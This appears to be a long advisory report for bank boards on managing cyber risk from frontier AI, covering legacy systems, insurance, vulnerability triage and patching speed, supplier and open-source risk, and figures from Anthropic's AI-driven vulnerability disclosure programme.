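The chair should hear within hours, rather than in the monthly report, about a suspected intrusion into an important service, a shutdown, or a serious flaw that the bank cannot fix within its limit. The board should accept that the first message will be incomplete, because executives who wait until they are certain will often report too late for anyone to help.

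### Old systems: replace, isolate or retain

The authorities want firms' spending and staffing decisions to take account of the extra danger from systems that their makers no longer support. A new flaw in such a system will normally stay unfixed for as long as the system runs.

A bank can begin by listing every system that is unsupported or will lose support in the next two or three years. Each entry should give the date support ends, the services that depend on the system, what can connect to it, and who is responsible for it. A bank can sometimes pay to extend support. Microsoft, for example, ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025 but sells businesses security updates for up to three further years. The list should show when any such extension ends.

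The bank then has three main choices for each system. **Replacement** is the only one that removes the problem, and it usually makes later patching easier, but it is slow and can go badly wrong. When TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform in April 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts, and the FCA and PRA later fined TSB £48.65 million.

**Isolation** means cutting every connection the system doesn't strictly need and monitoring the few that remain. It takes weeks or months rather than years, and it also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. But a payment database is useless without a connection to the payment app, so some route to it has to stay open.

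**Retaining the system with extra controls**, such as closer monitoring and fewer user accounts, is the cheapest choice. It suits a system that the bank will retire within a few months, or one that supports no important service and holds no sensitive data. The arrangement tends to become permanent, so the board should insist on an end date.

Suppose the bank runs its customers' standing orders on an unsupported server. A serious breach would cost £15 million. Replacing the server would cost £2.4 million and take 18 months. Isolation would cost £300,000 to set up and £200,000 a year to run, and extra controls would cost £100,000 a year. The table covers five years. These figures and the yearly chances of a breach in the table are invented.

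| Choice | Spending | Yearly chance of a serious breach | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | 10% | £7.5m | £7.5m |
| Retain with extra controls | £0.5m | 6% | £4.5m | £5.0m |
| Isolate | £1.3m | 2% | £1.5m | £2.8m |
| Replace | £2.4m | 10% for 18 months, then 1% | £2.8m | £5.2m |
| Isolate now, then replace | £3.0m | 2% for 18 months, then 1% | £1.0m | £4.0m |

Replacement alone does poorly because the old server stays exposed while the bank builds the new one. Isolation alone looks best if the yearly chance of a breach of the isolated server is 2%, as the bank hopes. Above about 4%, isolating the server now and then replacing it becomes cheaper. AISI's Zero Energy result, on a network with stronger controls, is a reason to doubt the 2%. A board shouldn't treat either figure as precise, but the comparison shows that it most needs to question how well isolation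 will work.

### What insurance can and cannot do

The authorities say firms should "consider whether they have appropriate insurance in place". A cyber policy usually covers the cost of investigators and lawyers, notifying customers and restoring data, as well as income lost during an outage and claims by people whose data the attackers stole. Theft of money often falls under a separate crime policy. After a theft like the one at Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, a bank's cyber policy could pay for the investigation but not the stolen millions. FCA rules also prevent firms from insuring themselves against FCA fines.

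The exclusions in a cyber insurance policy matter as much as its headline limit. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a state's security or its ability to function. An attack that stopped a country's payments might fall under this exclusion. The bank and its insurer could argue for months over who was behind it, especially if criminals and governments were using the same downloadable AI models.

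Some policies reduce cover for flaws that the policyholder left unpatched. Chubb, for example, has offered terms that allow 45 days to install a patch for a published flaw, after which the policyholder bears a growing share of the loss. A bank could meet that deadline and still be far too slow to stop an attacker who needs only hours or days. The bank should get the insurer's position in writing on unsupported systems, which may never receive a patch. UK law requires a business to present its risks fairly when it buys insurance, so the bank's list of old systems needs to match what it tells the insurer.

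Insurance cover for failures at suppliers is often narrower than cover for the bank's own systems. Its limit may be lower, or it may apply only to certain suppliers, and policies commonly exclude failures of power, telecoms and internet infrastructure. Correlated disruption is a problem for insurers as well as for the Bank of England, because one failure at a widely used supplier can lead to hundreds of claims at once.

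Insurance policy wording on AI is also changing. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These apply to harm caused by a company's own use of AI, not to attacks on the company. A UK board should still ask its broker at each renewal whether any of the firm's policies treat losses from AI-assisted attacks, or from failures of the firm's own AI tools, differently from other losses.

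Even a generous insurance policy does not restart payments. Cover for lost income often starts only after a waiting period, commonly eight hours or more, and by then our bank would have exceeded its six-hour tolerance. Some insurers provide valuable specialist help with recovery, but in an attack on many firms their other clients will be asking for it too.

### Signs that oversight is failing

A common failure is to report patching only as a percentage, because directors can't tell from it which services remain exposed. Suppose a bank had 5,000 patches to install last month and installed 98% of them on time. Three of the 100 it missed could be on the server that handles logins to the payment app. Another bank that installed only 90% on time might have no gaps in any important service.

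Exceptions that are repeatedly renewed are another sign. For example, an executive might accept the risk of an old server for six months, then renew the exception four times without new evidence or a budget for replacement. The board can catch this by asking how often each exception has been renewed.

A firm may also buy an AI security tool and treat the purchase as its answer to frontier AI. The authorities warned in November that access to advanced AI "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence". The FCA's review of firms' experience, which Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarised in September, likewise stressed the harness (the tools, workflows and controls around a model). If the purchase proposal doesn't fund staff to check the tool's findings and fix the flaws it finds, the firm will probably have a longer backlog of unresolved findings.

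Management attention can also become lopsided. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risk over the next two years. Asked where awareness of frontier AI had most increased management attention, 64% chose vulnerability management and patching, Financial News reports. Patching is a sensible place to start, and the survey doesn't show that firms are neglecting anything else. But a board that has discussed patching at every meeting since May without seeing the result of a timed recovery doesn't know whether the bank could restore payments before the end of the day.

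## Finding, ranking and fixing vulnerabilities faster

The authorities ask for the biggest change to a firm's daily work in vulnerability management, where they want firms to fix many more flaws, faster, without causing outages. But firms told the FCA in its September review that they were now discovering flaws faster than they could respond to them.

On 1 May, two weeks before the joint statement, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to software of every kind. He said the industry had built up technical debt by favouring short-term gains over resilient products, and that AI was now helping skilled people exploit the resulting weaknesses. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, discoveries that would once have taken years could come much closer together. The wave is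 partly deliberate because, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* explains, software makers were using restricted models to fix their products while the public and criminals still had no access.

To deal with a flaw, a bank has to know what systems it has, find the flaw, check that it is real, decide how urgent it is, test and install a fix, and confirm that the fix worked. If the bank speeds up only one of these steps, the backlog of flaws moves to the next.

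### Knowing what there is to fix

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man argues for an inventory because "you cannot patch systems that you do not know exist." For each piece of software, the bank with the payment app needs to record its version, the machines that run it, whether anyone can reach it from the internet, which business service depends on it and who is responsible for it.

A bank without such a list can still cope when suppliers rarely announce serious flaws. Suppose it emails ten teams after each announcement to ask whether they use the affected product. If announcements rise from five a month to 50, its enquiries rise from 50 to 500, and the bank may take longer to find out whether it is affected than an attacker needs to exploit the flaw.

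Attackers can also use AI tools to rapidly identify which software versions an organisation runs and match them with published flaws. FS-ISAC, an international body through which financial firms share information on cyber threats, warned about this in April in *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). It therefore wants firms to keep a real-time inventory that supports same-day decisions. FS-ISAC's July update added that firms should amend the inventory whenever they take on a new system, supplier or AI model, and not only at periodic reviews.

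### Finding flaws

Banks learn about flaws from suppliers' announcements, scanners that compare installed software with lists of known flaws, specialist testers and, increasingly, AI models that read their own code. Flaws in a bank's own code are extra work because its programmers, rather than a supplier, have to write the patch.

Many firms scan on a fixed schedule. Earlier NCSC guidance recommended that organisations assess their entire estate at least once a month, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. If a bank scans on the first of the month and a dangerous flaw appears on the second, the bank could take more than four weeks to notice. That delay was tolerable when attackers usually needed weeks or months to develop an exploit.

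The number of flaws can overstate the work needed to fix them. A security executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* noted that Mozilla had just fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos in its Firefox browser, compared with 22 found by an earlier Claude model. One browser update can close many flaws at once, so a bank doesn't need a separate project for each. Counting the changes a bank has to make is usually more useful than counting the flaws it has found.

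### Triage and the growing backlog

Triage means sorting reported vulnerabilities by whether they are real and how urgent they are. The bank first removes duplicates, reports about software it doesn't run, and findings that are wrong or harmless in practice. For example, an AI model might report that an overlong customer name will crash part of the login code, and a programmer might then find that an earlier check rejects any name longer than 60 characters. The report was correct about that code, but an attacker could not use the flaw unless somebody removed the check.

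Firms told the FCA that without the right tools and knowledge of their systems, models could produce large numbers of findings that were technically possible but hard to validate. They said specialists might discount a substantial share of these findings, but the rest could still put considerable pressure on the people who make the fixes.

To see why, suppose the bank used to receive 600 findings a month and could fix all of them. Findings then triple to 1,800, but it can still fix only 600. For simplicity, this example assumes that each finding that survives triage needs one change.

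| | Before | Findings triple | Findings triple and triage removes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings each month | 600 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Findings that need a fix | 600 | 1,800 | 720 |
| Fixes the bank can make | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Monthly growth in backlog | 0 | 1,200 | 120 |
| Backlog after a year | 0 | 14,400 | 1,440 |
| Time to clear that backlog if no more findings arrive | – | 24 months | 2.4 months |

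Triage cuts the growth of the backlog by 90%, more than a few extra engineers could. To stop the remaining growth, the bank would have to fix 20% more vulnerabilities or find good reasons to remove two thirds of the findings instead of 60%.

Triage also takes time. At 20 minutes each, 600 findings a month take 200 hours to triage, and 1,800 take 600 hours, which is the work of about four full-time specialists. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) lists false positives and validation effort among the constraints firms may face as they use AI to look for more flaws. Some tools reduce the work by having several AI agents check one another's findings before a person sees them.

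A bank under this pressure may dismiss findings too readily. In the example, it dismisses 1,080 a month. If only 1% of those dismissals are wrong, nobody works on about 11 real flaws each month. The bank can estimate its error rate by having a second specialist re-examine a random sample of dismissed findings, and it should check more of those that concern important business services.

### Why severity alone puts the work in the wrong order

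The urgency of a backlog of 1,440 flaws depends on which flaws are in it. Many firms rank flaws by their score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The published base score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage this could do to the affected system. It is the same for every organisation, so it cannot reflect whether the system runs a bank's payments or its staff training. Users can adjust the score for their own circumstances, but this takes work and many don't.

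Deadlines for fixing a flaw often depend on its severity score. The draft pattern in *Vulnerability Management and Patching* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026) allows 30 days for a medium flaw and 90 for a low one, then adjusts these limits for known exploitation and the importance of the system. A bank that leaves out the adjustment can leave a flaw that attackers are already exploiting in an important system unfixed for up to 90 days.

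Suppose our bank learns of two flaws on the same morning:

| | Flaw in a training server | Flaw in the payment app's login page |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 9.8 (critical) | 6.5 (medium) |
| What it allows | Full control of the server | Unlimited guesses at customers' passwords |
| Evidence of exploitation | None known | Criminals are using it against other banks |
| Reachable from the internet | No | Yes |
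| Service affected | Staff training, with no customer data | Payments, an important business service |

Ranking by severity alone would be a serious mistake here, because the bank would fix the training server first and might leave the login page for a month. Criminals can reach the login page now, already know how to exploit it, and can use it to steal from customers. An attacker would have to get into the bank's network before they could use the training server.

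The login flaw scores lower because it doesn't give an attacker control of the server. It becomes dangerous when combined with another weakness, in this case customers' weak passwords. Frontier AI makes such combinations a bigger concern. Firms told the FCA that models could chain several lower-rated flaws into an attack route that traditional scanning had not revealed. Some of these firms now rank flaws by the disruption a whole attack path could cause instead of by each flaw's individual rating.

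Chaining also means that the bank should not ignore the training server. If the server shares a password or a network connection with a payments system, an attacker could use it to help reach that system. The bank should check that the server is isolated and then fix it in the ordinary monthly round.

Two public tools can help with ranking. The American cyber security agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA adds few flaws compared with the number that software makers disclose (SQ Magazine reports seven additions on 13 April 2026 and eight on 20 April), so a match with the catalogue is a strong reason to act. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. Neither tool helps with a flaw in the bank's own code that only the bank knows about.

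The NCSC recommends a risk-based method such as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorisation (SSVC), which replaces the severity score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, the user considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attack could be automated, how much control it would give the attacker and how much it would harm the organisation's work and the public. The answers determine how soon to act, from the normal update cycle to as soon as possible. A bank with a good inventory can automate most of this and leave the difficult cases to specialists.

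FS-ISAC disagrees with this approach on one point. In April it advised firms to assume that attackers were exploiting, or would soon exploit, every vulnerability. It argued that older methods relied on attackers having to choose where to spend their effort, and that AI removes that constraint. But if a bank treats all 720 flaws as equally likely to be attacked, it can rank them only by exposure and the service affected. A sensible compromise is to move a flaw up the list if it is known to be exploited, but never to move one down because no exploitation is known, since exploits can now appear so quickly.

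### How fast CMORG, the NCSC and FS-ISAC want firms to move

The guidance that appeared around the statement is more specific about speed, though none of it binds UK firms.

| | NCSC, 1 May | CMORG, 4 June | FS-ISAC, 19 April and July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster, more often and at scale | From weeks to days, in some cases hours | April: "days, not weeks". July: hours or days, depending on exposure and risk |
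| Order | Internet-facing systems, then critical security systems | Targets based on risk | External systems, then internal ones |
| When a patch is missing or hard to install | Bring unsupported systems back into support or replace them | Use temporary controls if immediate patching is impossible | End long-standing exceptions where a patch exists, and don't assume that other controls are enough |
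| Disruption | Plan for trade-offs | Balance speed against the availability of services | Put clearing the backlog ahead of non-critical upgrades and product launches |
| Old versions | Replace what cannot be supported | Remove or isolate | April: at most two major versions behind. July: at most one |

The sources agree that firms should first protect the systems that attackers can reach. Good evidence supports this. The NCSC (2023) and its allies found that in 2022 attackers exploited older, known flaws more than new ones and targeted unpatched systems connected to the internet. The NCSC also puts critical security systems ahead of other internal ones, which makes sense because an intruder who controls the system that manages staff accounts may not need to exploit anything else.

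FS-ISAC and CMORG differ most on how much disruption to accept. FS-ISAC tells firms to treat a backlog as an operational risk rather than "compliance debt", and to delay product launches if necessary. CMORG gives more weight to keeping services running. According to Financial Institutions News, it wants firms to update their risk appetite to explicitly support rapid fixes and the trade-offs with availability, and to agree emergency routes in advance. A&O Shearman says CMORG expects to revise its guidance as the technology develops.

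FS-ISAC and CMORG disagree less about temporary controls than they first appear to. FS-ISAC objects to a bank that has a patch but keeps relying on a firewall instead, while CMORG is addressing banks that cannot install the patch yet. Both would accept a bank using the firewall for three days while it tests the patch, but not for three months.

FS-ISAC shortened its timescale between April and July, after hearing from members that had access to frontier models. It explains its reasoning but gives no measurements of how much a delay of, say, two days raises the chance of a breach. The targets reflect the judgement of experienced practitioners, and a firm has some freedom to set its own.

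They are still a long way from older standards. Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed certification scheme, gives organisations 14 days to install important security updates. The Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce (2026) says this is now "a hard requirement" and was already a stretch for some businesses. The 14-day limit applies to flaws that the supplier rates as high-risk or critical, or that score at least 7 under CVSS. Our bank's login flaw scores 6.5, so it could fall outside the limit.

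European authorities have been blunter than the UK's. The European Systemic Risk Board warned in July that frontier AI could turn vulnerabilities into attacks in "a matter of minutes or hours", according to Ropes & Gray's *What You Need to Know — and Do — Now*. The European Central Bank told major eurozone lenders to produce action plans by the end of October.

A bank can turn this into a short set of targets. Its board has already allowed 48 hours for fixing serious flaws in internet-facing parts of the payment service, and might reduce that to 12 hours if attackers are already using the flaw. It might allow a week for serious flaws in internal parts of the service and a month for systems like the training server. Only a small share of the 720 monthly fixes would then need emergency treatment, which makes the 12-hour target realistic.

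### Exposure management

In their November practices, the Bank, PRA and FCA encouraged firms to move from periodic patching to exposure management, which means continuously tracking and dealing with every weakness an attacker could use. According to Financial News, this includes misconfigurations and other security gaps as well as software flaws. The authorities want firms to start with external-facing systems and work inwards.

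Suppose an engineer at the bank opens a customer database to the internet on 3 June to fix a problem and forgets to close it. The software is up to date, so a patching report shows nothing wrong. A monthly scan might find the open database on 1 July, 28 days later. With continuous external monitoring, the bank could find it within an hour and close it in minutes without a patch.

Exposure management therefore gives the bank more ways to fix a problem. The bank can switch off a feature, close a connection or remove an account, and many of these changes are quicker to make and easier to reverse than a software update. But exposure management produces more findings, so a bank that adopts it before fixing its triage process will increase its backlog.

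The authorities accept that firms may use AI for this work, but warn that advanced systems can give different results when they repeat an assessment. A bank shouldn't close a finding just because a second AI scan didn't report it.

### Hot patching and other automatic updates

The November practices also encourage automatic patching where feasible, and hot patching in particular. A hot patch changes software while it is running, so the service doesn't have to restart. In May, the NCSC similarly advised organisations to switch on suppliers' secure hot-patching features where they exist.

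The bank in the earlier example has 720 fixes to make each month and the capacity for 600. If suppliers can install 240 of them automatically as routine updates, with almost no work for the bank's staff, 480 remain. The bank then has room for another 120 fixes a month and can start to reduce its backlog, and its engineers have more time for the changes that need care.

Hot patching is only possible if the supplier offers it. Many older systems cannot use it, and some changes are too deep to make without a restart. It avoids the interruption of installing a patch, but the patch itself may still be faulty. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many of them could not restart properly, so staff had to repair them by hand. The update was not a hot patch, but it shows how quickly an automatic change can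 cause trouble when it goes to every computer at once.

The bank can reasonably let web browsers on office computers update automatically as updates arrive. It would do better to stage automatic updates to the servers that process payments, installing them first on a test system and then on a few live servers, and pausing after each stage.

### Testing and installing a fix without stopping payments

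Banks have to test patches carefully, but Deloitte points out that their approval chains and fixed deployment windows were not designed for continuous patching on a large scale.

Much of the resulting delay is waiting time. Suppose a patch arrives on a Friday, the committee that approves changes meets on Thursdays, and the bank installs approved changes on Sunday nights. The patch waits nine days even if the tests take only three hours. If the IT manager on duty already has the power to install emergency patches, the bank can skip most of that wait without testing any less. Before it spends money on faster tools, the bank should record how long its last 50 patches spent at each step. The FCA lists validation, engineering staff, patch testing, emergency approvals and evidence of closure as possible bottlenecks.

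Automated tests are the best way to shorten the time not spent waiting. For the payment app, a set of tests could log in as a fictitious customer, check the balance, send a payment, then try to send more money than the account holds and confirm that the bank refuses. A computer can check all the important cases in minutes after every change, while a person might need a day. FS-ISAC wants firms to have such tests for all their applications, and in July it added that firms should automate approvals and installation where possible.

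Testing quality matters more than the number of changes. Suppose 2% of changes fail and staff have to undo or repair them, though most of these failures would not stop a service. With 600 changes a month, the bank has 12 failures. With 720, it has about 14, which its staff can probably manage. But if they rush and the failure rate doubles to 4%, those 720 changes lead to about 29 failures. If better tests instead cut the rate to 1%, the bank has about seven, fewer than before it sped up.

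**Staged release** limits the damage from the failures that remain. Suppose the bank's 12 servers equally share 40,000 payments an hour, and a faulty patch makes payments fail for half an hour before anyone notices. Patching all 12 servers at once would disrupt 20,000 payments, while patching only one would disrupt about 1,700. However, the other 11 servers stay vulnerable while the bank watches the first. A 30-minute pause may be enough if the flaw is urgent, but the bank can wait a day if it is routine.

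**Rollback** means returning to the previous version. The bank has to prepare for it before installing the patch and should practise it. Rollback isn't always possible. If an update changes the format of the account database, the old version of the software may be unable to read it, and the bank could lose payments made since the change. Rollback also restores the flaw, so the bank needs another form of protection until it has a working patch.

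**Temporary controls** can provide that protection. The bank can block suspicious messages before they reach the login page, limit the number of password guesses, require an additional check for new devices or switch off the vulnerable feature. These controls are often ready within an hour. But a filter that stops one version of an attack may miss another, and an attacker with an AI model can try many versions with little effort. If customers can manage without the feature, switching it off is usually more reliable than filtering.

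### When it is reasonable to delay

A calculation can help the bank decide whether to test a patch for longer. Suppose installing the login patch tonight, after brief tests, carries a 5% chance of an outage that would cost £400,000. Two more days of testing would reduce the chance to 1%, saving an expected £16,000. But an intrusion during those two days would cost the bank £30 million.

On these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in is below about 1 in 3,750 on each of the two days. Criminals are already exploiting this flaw at other banks, so the real chance is surely higher, and the bank should install the patch tonight. If a temporary control would stop nine attacks in ten, the bank could wait if the daily chance of a break-in without the control were below about 1 in 375, ten times the earlier limit. That limit is still low, but it might justify a short delay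 for a flaw that attackers have not yet started to use.

Delaying a patch is often the better choice for systems that attackers cannot easily reach. The bank should take the extra two days if the faulty part is deep inside the network, a breach would do little harm, and a bad patch could stop payments on payday. It can also justify a delay if tests show that the patch breaks something, or if the system must first finish processing the day's payments.

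In each of these cases, the bank should write down what it is waiting for, what protects the system in the meantime and when it will install the patch. It should watch for attempts to use the flaw and reconsider the delay at once if they begin.

### Checking that the fix worked

A bank making hundreds of changes a month can easily record a flaw as fixed when it is not. Suppose a technician patches 11 of 12 payment servers, the last fails to restart properly with the new version, and the tracking system closes the task automatically. An attacker will reach the vulnerable server about once in every 12 attempts.

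The bank should therefore check which version each server is running, not whether someone has completed the task. For the most serious flaws, it should also repeat the original attack in a safe test. Much of this checking can be automated, but the bank needs to include it when estimating how many fixes it can make, because counting only installations will make the estimate too high.

A patch also does nothing about an intruder who got in before the bank installed it. New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations patching urgent flaws to review their logs for signs of compromise from before the patch. For the login flaw, the bank would look for unusual numbers of failed passwords, then for successful logins from the same sources, and then for new payees or changed phone numbers on those accounts. If it finds any, it has an incident to deal with as well as a patch to install.

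## Managing suppliers and open-source software

Even if a bank patches its own systems within hours, a flaw in someone else's software can still take down its payment service. In the FCA's published text, the authorities say firms should be able to "identify, monitor, and manage external applications, libraries, and services integrated into their networks". A library is ready-made code that programmers include in their own software. For the bank with the payment app, the request covers the fraud-screening service, the operating system on its servers and the open-source code inside the app.

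Firms should also be ready to fix, at scale, vulnerabilities that third parties identify. A supplier may announce a flaw in its product, or someone outside the firm may email about a flaw in its login page. The firm needs one published address for such reports and a team that reads them every day. Otherwise, a warning could go unread for a week among customer complaints.

### Mapping suppliers to services

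The purchasing department's list of contracts is a poor place to start, because a cheap supplier can be essential and an expensive one dispensable. It is better to start with an important business service and ask what has to work for it to run. For payments, the bank might find this:

| What the payment service needs | Direct supplier | What the supplier depends on | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
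| Fraud screening | A screening company | Cloud provider A | The bank cannot safely release payments |
| Link to the payment system | A payments technology company | Cloud provider A | Payments to other banks stop |
| Login codes by text message | A messaging company | Mobile networks | Customers with new phones cannot log in |
| Account database software | A software maker | Many open-source libraries | Everything stops |

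The bank has no contract with cloud provider A, yet one failure there would stop both fraud screening and the link to the payment system. The bank can find this out only by asking each supplier where it runs its service and which companies it couldn't operate without. The bank can stop following a chain when it reaches a company whose failure would not push payments beyond their impact tolerance.

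The map should also include AI suppliers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a Bank of England and FCA survey found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems. If the bank uses an outside model to triage vulnerabilities, it should know how it would continue that work if the provider withdrew the model during a busy week.

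### Listing the components in each product

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a software product. Each entry normally gives the component's name, version and supplier, and what it depends on. Two standard formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, let a computer search thousands of these lists at once, so a bank can find out in minutes which of its products contain a faulty library.

The list has to include the components that other components depend on. In December 2021 a critical flaw emerged in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to record their activity. Google found that more than 80% of the affected published Java packages used Log4j only indirectly, through another component, often five levels down. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act only requires manufacturers to list top-level components, so a bank that accepts a list written to that minimum could miss this kind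 of flaw.

An SBOM describes one version of a product, so the bank needs a new one with each release. A product can also contain a faulty library without an attacker being able to reach the fault. Some suppliers publish a separate statement, known as a VEX, on whether a flaw in a component affects their product. The bank can't install the fix itself for a service that the supplier runs on its own machines, but it can still use an SBOM to work out what to ask the supplier.

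The bank then has to match its lists against new disclosures, at least daily and preferably automatically. It shouldn't rely only on CVE numbers, the best-known public identifiers for flaws. By 2 November, the flaws found in Anthropic's disclosure programme had received 230 CVE records but 503 advisories on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing a CVE record or an advisory, so for the libraries that matter most, the bank should follow new releases as well as security notices.

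### Contract terms and life without the supplier

The 48-hour limit for serious flaws does little to protect the bank if a supplier can take a month to report one. Delays also add up along a supply chain. If three companies each take the 72 hours their contracts allow to pass on a warning, the bank hears about the flaw after nine days. Once the flaw is public, the bank can learn of it sooner by monitoring disclosures itself, but before then only the supplier can warn it.

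For the fraud-screening company, the bank might ask for these terms (the periods are illustrative):

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Notice | Warn the bank within 24 hours of confirming a serious flaw, even if no patch exists |
| Patch time | 48 hours if attackers are using the flaw, seven days for other serious flaws |
| Components | Supply an SBOM with every release |
| Subcontractors | Hold them to the same notice period |
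| Proof | State which versions contain the fix and let the bank test them |
| Exit | Continue the service for nine months after either side ends the contract, and return the bank's data in a usable format |

Early notice of a vulnerability is often more useful to a bank than a fast patch, because the bank can restrict a connection or switch off a feature while it waits. But a supplier may reasonably withhold technical details until a patch is ready, since any client it tells could leak them.

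A small bank can't rewrite a global cloud provider's standard contract, but it can establish who does what. Regulators call the split of duties between a provider and its clients the "shared responsibility model". Typically, the provider patches the physical machines and the bank patches whatever it installs on them. A component in between goes unpatched if each assumes the other is looking after it.

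Some suppliers will fail or fall behind despite their contracts. Bailey told Parliament that firms should plan for scenarios in which attackers have compromised a third party's infrastructure. Our bank could prepare its own simple backup rules for fraud screening, such as releasing small payments to people the customer has paid before and holding the rest.

Suppose those rules would release 85% of payments. On payday, the bank would hold 22,500 of its 150,000 payments an hour and reach its limit of 300,000 delayed payments after more than 13 hours instead of two. More fraud would get through, so the bank should decide in advance how long it will accept that. Replacing the screening company could take most of a year, so the exit period in the contract matters.

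### Why open-source code needs separate treatment

A bank cannot get any of those contract terms for most open-source software. Its developers usually give it away under a licence that disclaims responsibility for faults. They have no duty to tell the bank about faults or to fix them, and may not know that the bank uses their software.

Open-source projects may also have very few maintainers. XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in many versions of Linux, depended largely on one volunteer. Over about two years, somebody using the name Jia Tan helped with the project, gained the volunteer's trust and planted a back door in two releases. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. The organisations exposed were those that had installed the newest version immediately, so even a bank in a hurry to update should test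 open-source updates and get them from a trusted distributor.

One advantage of open-source code is that the bank can read it, repair it and run the repaired version without asking anyone. This is realistic for a small flaw in an important library, but the bank then has to maintain its own version until the official one includes the fix. Sending the maintainers the repair and a test that demonstrates the flaw saves them work and can let the bank return to the official version sooner.

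The bank should check whether the libraries its payments depend on have had a recent update, how many people can approve one and how quickly they dealt with earlier flaws. It can pay a company that maintains the code for support, contribute money or programmers' time, or move to a better-maintained alternative.

### What Anthropic's disclosure programme found

Anthropic's attempt to find and report flaws in open-source software gives the best public measure of how overstretched maintainers are. Its *Glasswing initial update* says the company had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. By 22 May the model had found 23,019 candidate flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical severity.

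A candidate is a possible flaw that the model has flagged but no one has confirmed. Outside security firms try to reproduce it, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings directly to maintainers without that check. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, and Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, recorded several of the May figures. The May figure for confirmed flaws comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*.

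| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The November figures include findings by other Claude models. Reviewers had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they examined, so most reports deserve attention. That rate may not hold for the unexamined findings, because Anthropic prioritises those that look most serious.

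The model was less reliable at rating the severity of flaws than at finding real ones. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that by late May the company and its reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and that over 90% were real. The Next Web reports that 1,094 of them, about 62%, were confirmed as high or critical. A bank that receives AI-generated reports should therefore check how serious each flaw is before it calls in staff at night.

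Maintainers have fallen much further behind on patching. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, while maintainers patched about 23. The number of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share patched doubled from 6% to 12%.

In June the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Some delay was to be expected then, because the programme was new and patches take time, but time alone no longer explains the low number. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of that group in more than five months.

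Some of the remaining reports may be wrong, since 3,225 of the 5,087 were sent without an independent check. Others describe real flaws that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports, leaving more than 1,400 unanswered.

Anthropic now also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it releases the details, anyone can check that they match. This partly answers Schneier's complaint, but outsiders still can't judge how important the findings are while they remain secret.

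Slow patching gives a bank fewer fixes to install now but leaves it exposed for longer. If a bank uses 100 of the 680 projects and the flaws are evenly spread, it would currently receive three or four fixes a week from this programme. That would rise to about 25 a week if maintainers cleared the whole backlog in six months. Until a flaw is patched, an attacker with a similar model could find it in the bank's systems. Finders usually keep a flaw private for about 90 days, and under common industry practice they may then publish it even if no patch exists. The bank's plan for open-source flaws therefore has to include temporary controls.

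### One library flaw, from disclosure to the last copy

One flaw on the dashboard, CVE-2026-56132, is in libexpat, a free library that reads XML, a format widely used for payment files. An XML file can begin with a section that defines its structure. If overly deep nesting in that section is combined with references to outside files, libexpat can write data beyond the memory set aside for it. Such errors can crash a program and sometimes let an attacker take control of it. The dashboard rates this one as medium.

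The flaw is real, but the bank and the dates that follow are invented. On Monday at 9 a.m. the maintainers publish the flaw and a fixed version. By 10 a.m. the bank has matched the notice to its SBOMs and found 66 copies:

| Where the copy is | Copies | What removes the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The servers' operating system | 40 | The operating system maker's patch and a restart of the programs that use the library |
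| The Python programming language, which includes its own copy | 12 | A new version of Python |
| The bank's own program for reading payment files | 12 | Rebuilding the program with the fixed library |
| Fraud-screening software that runs on the bank's machines | 2 | A new version from the supplier |

Business customers upload payment files through the bank's website, so anyone who controls a customer's account could send a malicious file. The bank therefore treats the flaw as serious despite its medium rating. Payment files never need a definition section, so by noon the bank is rejecting any upload that contains one.

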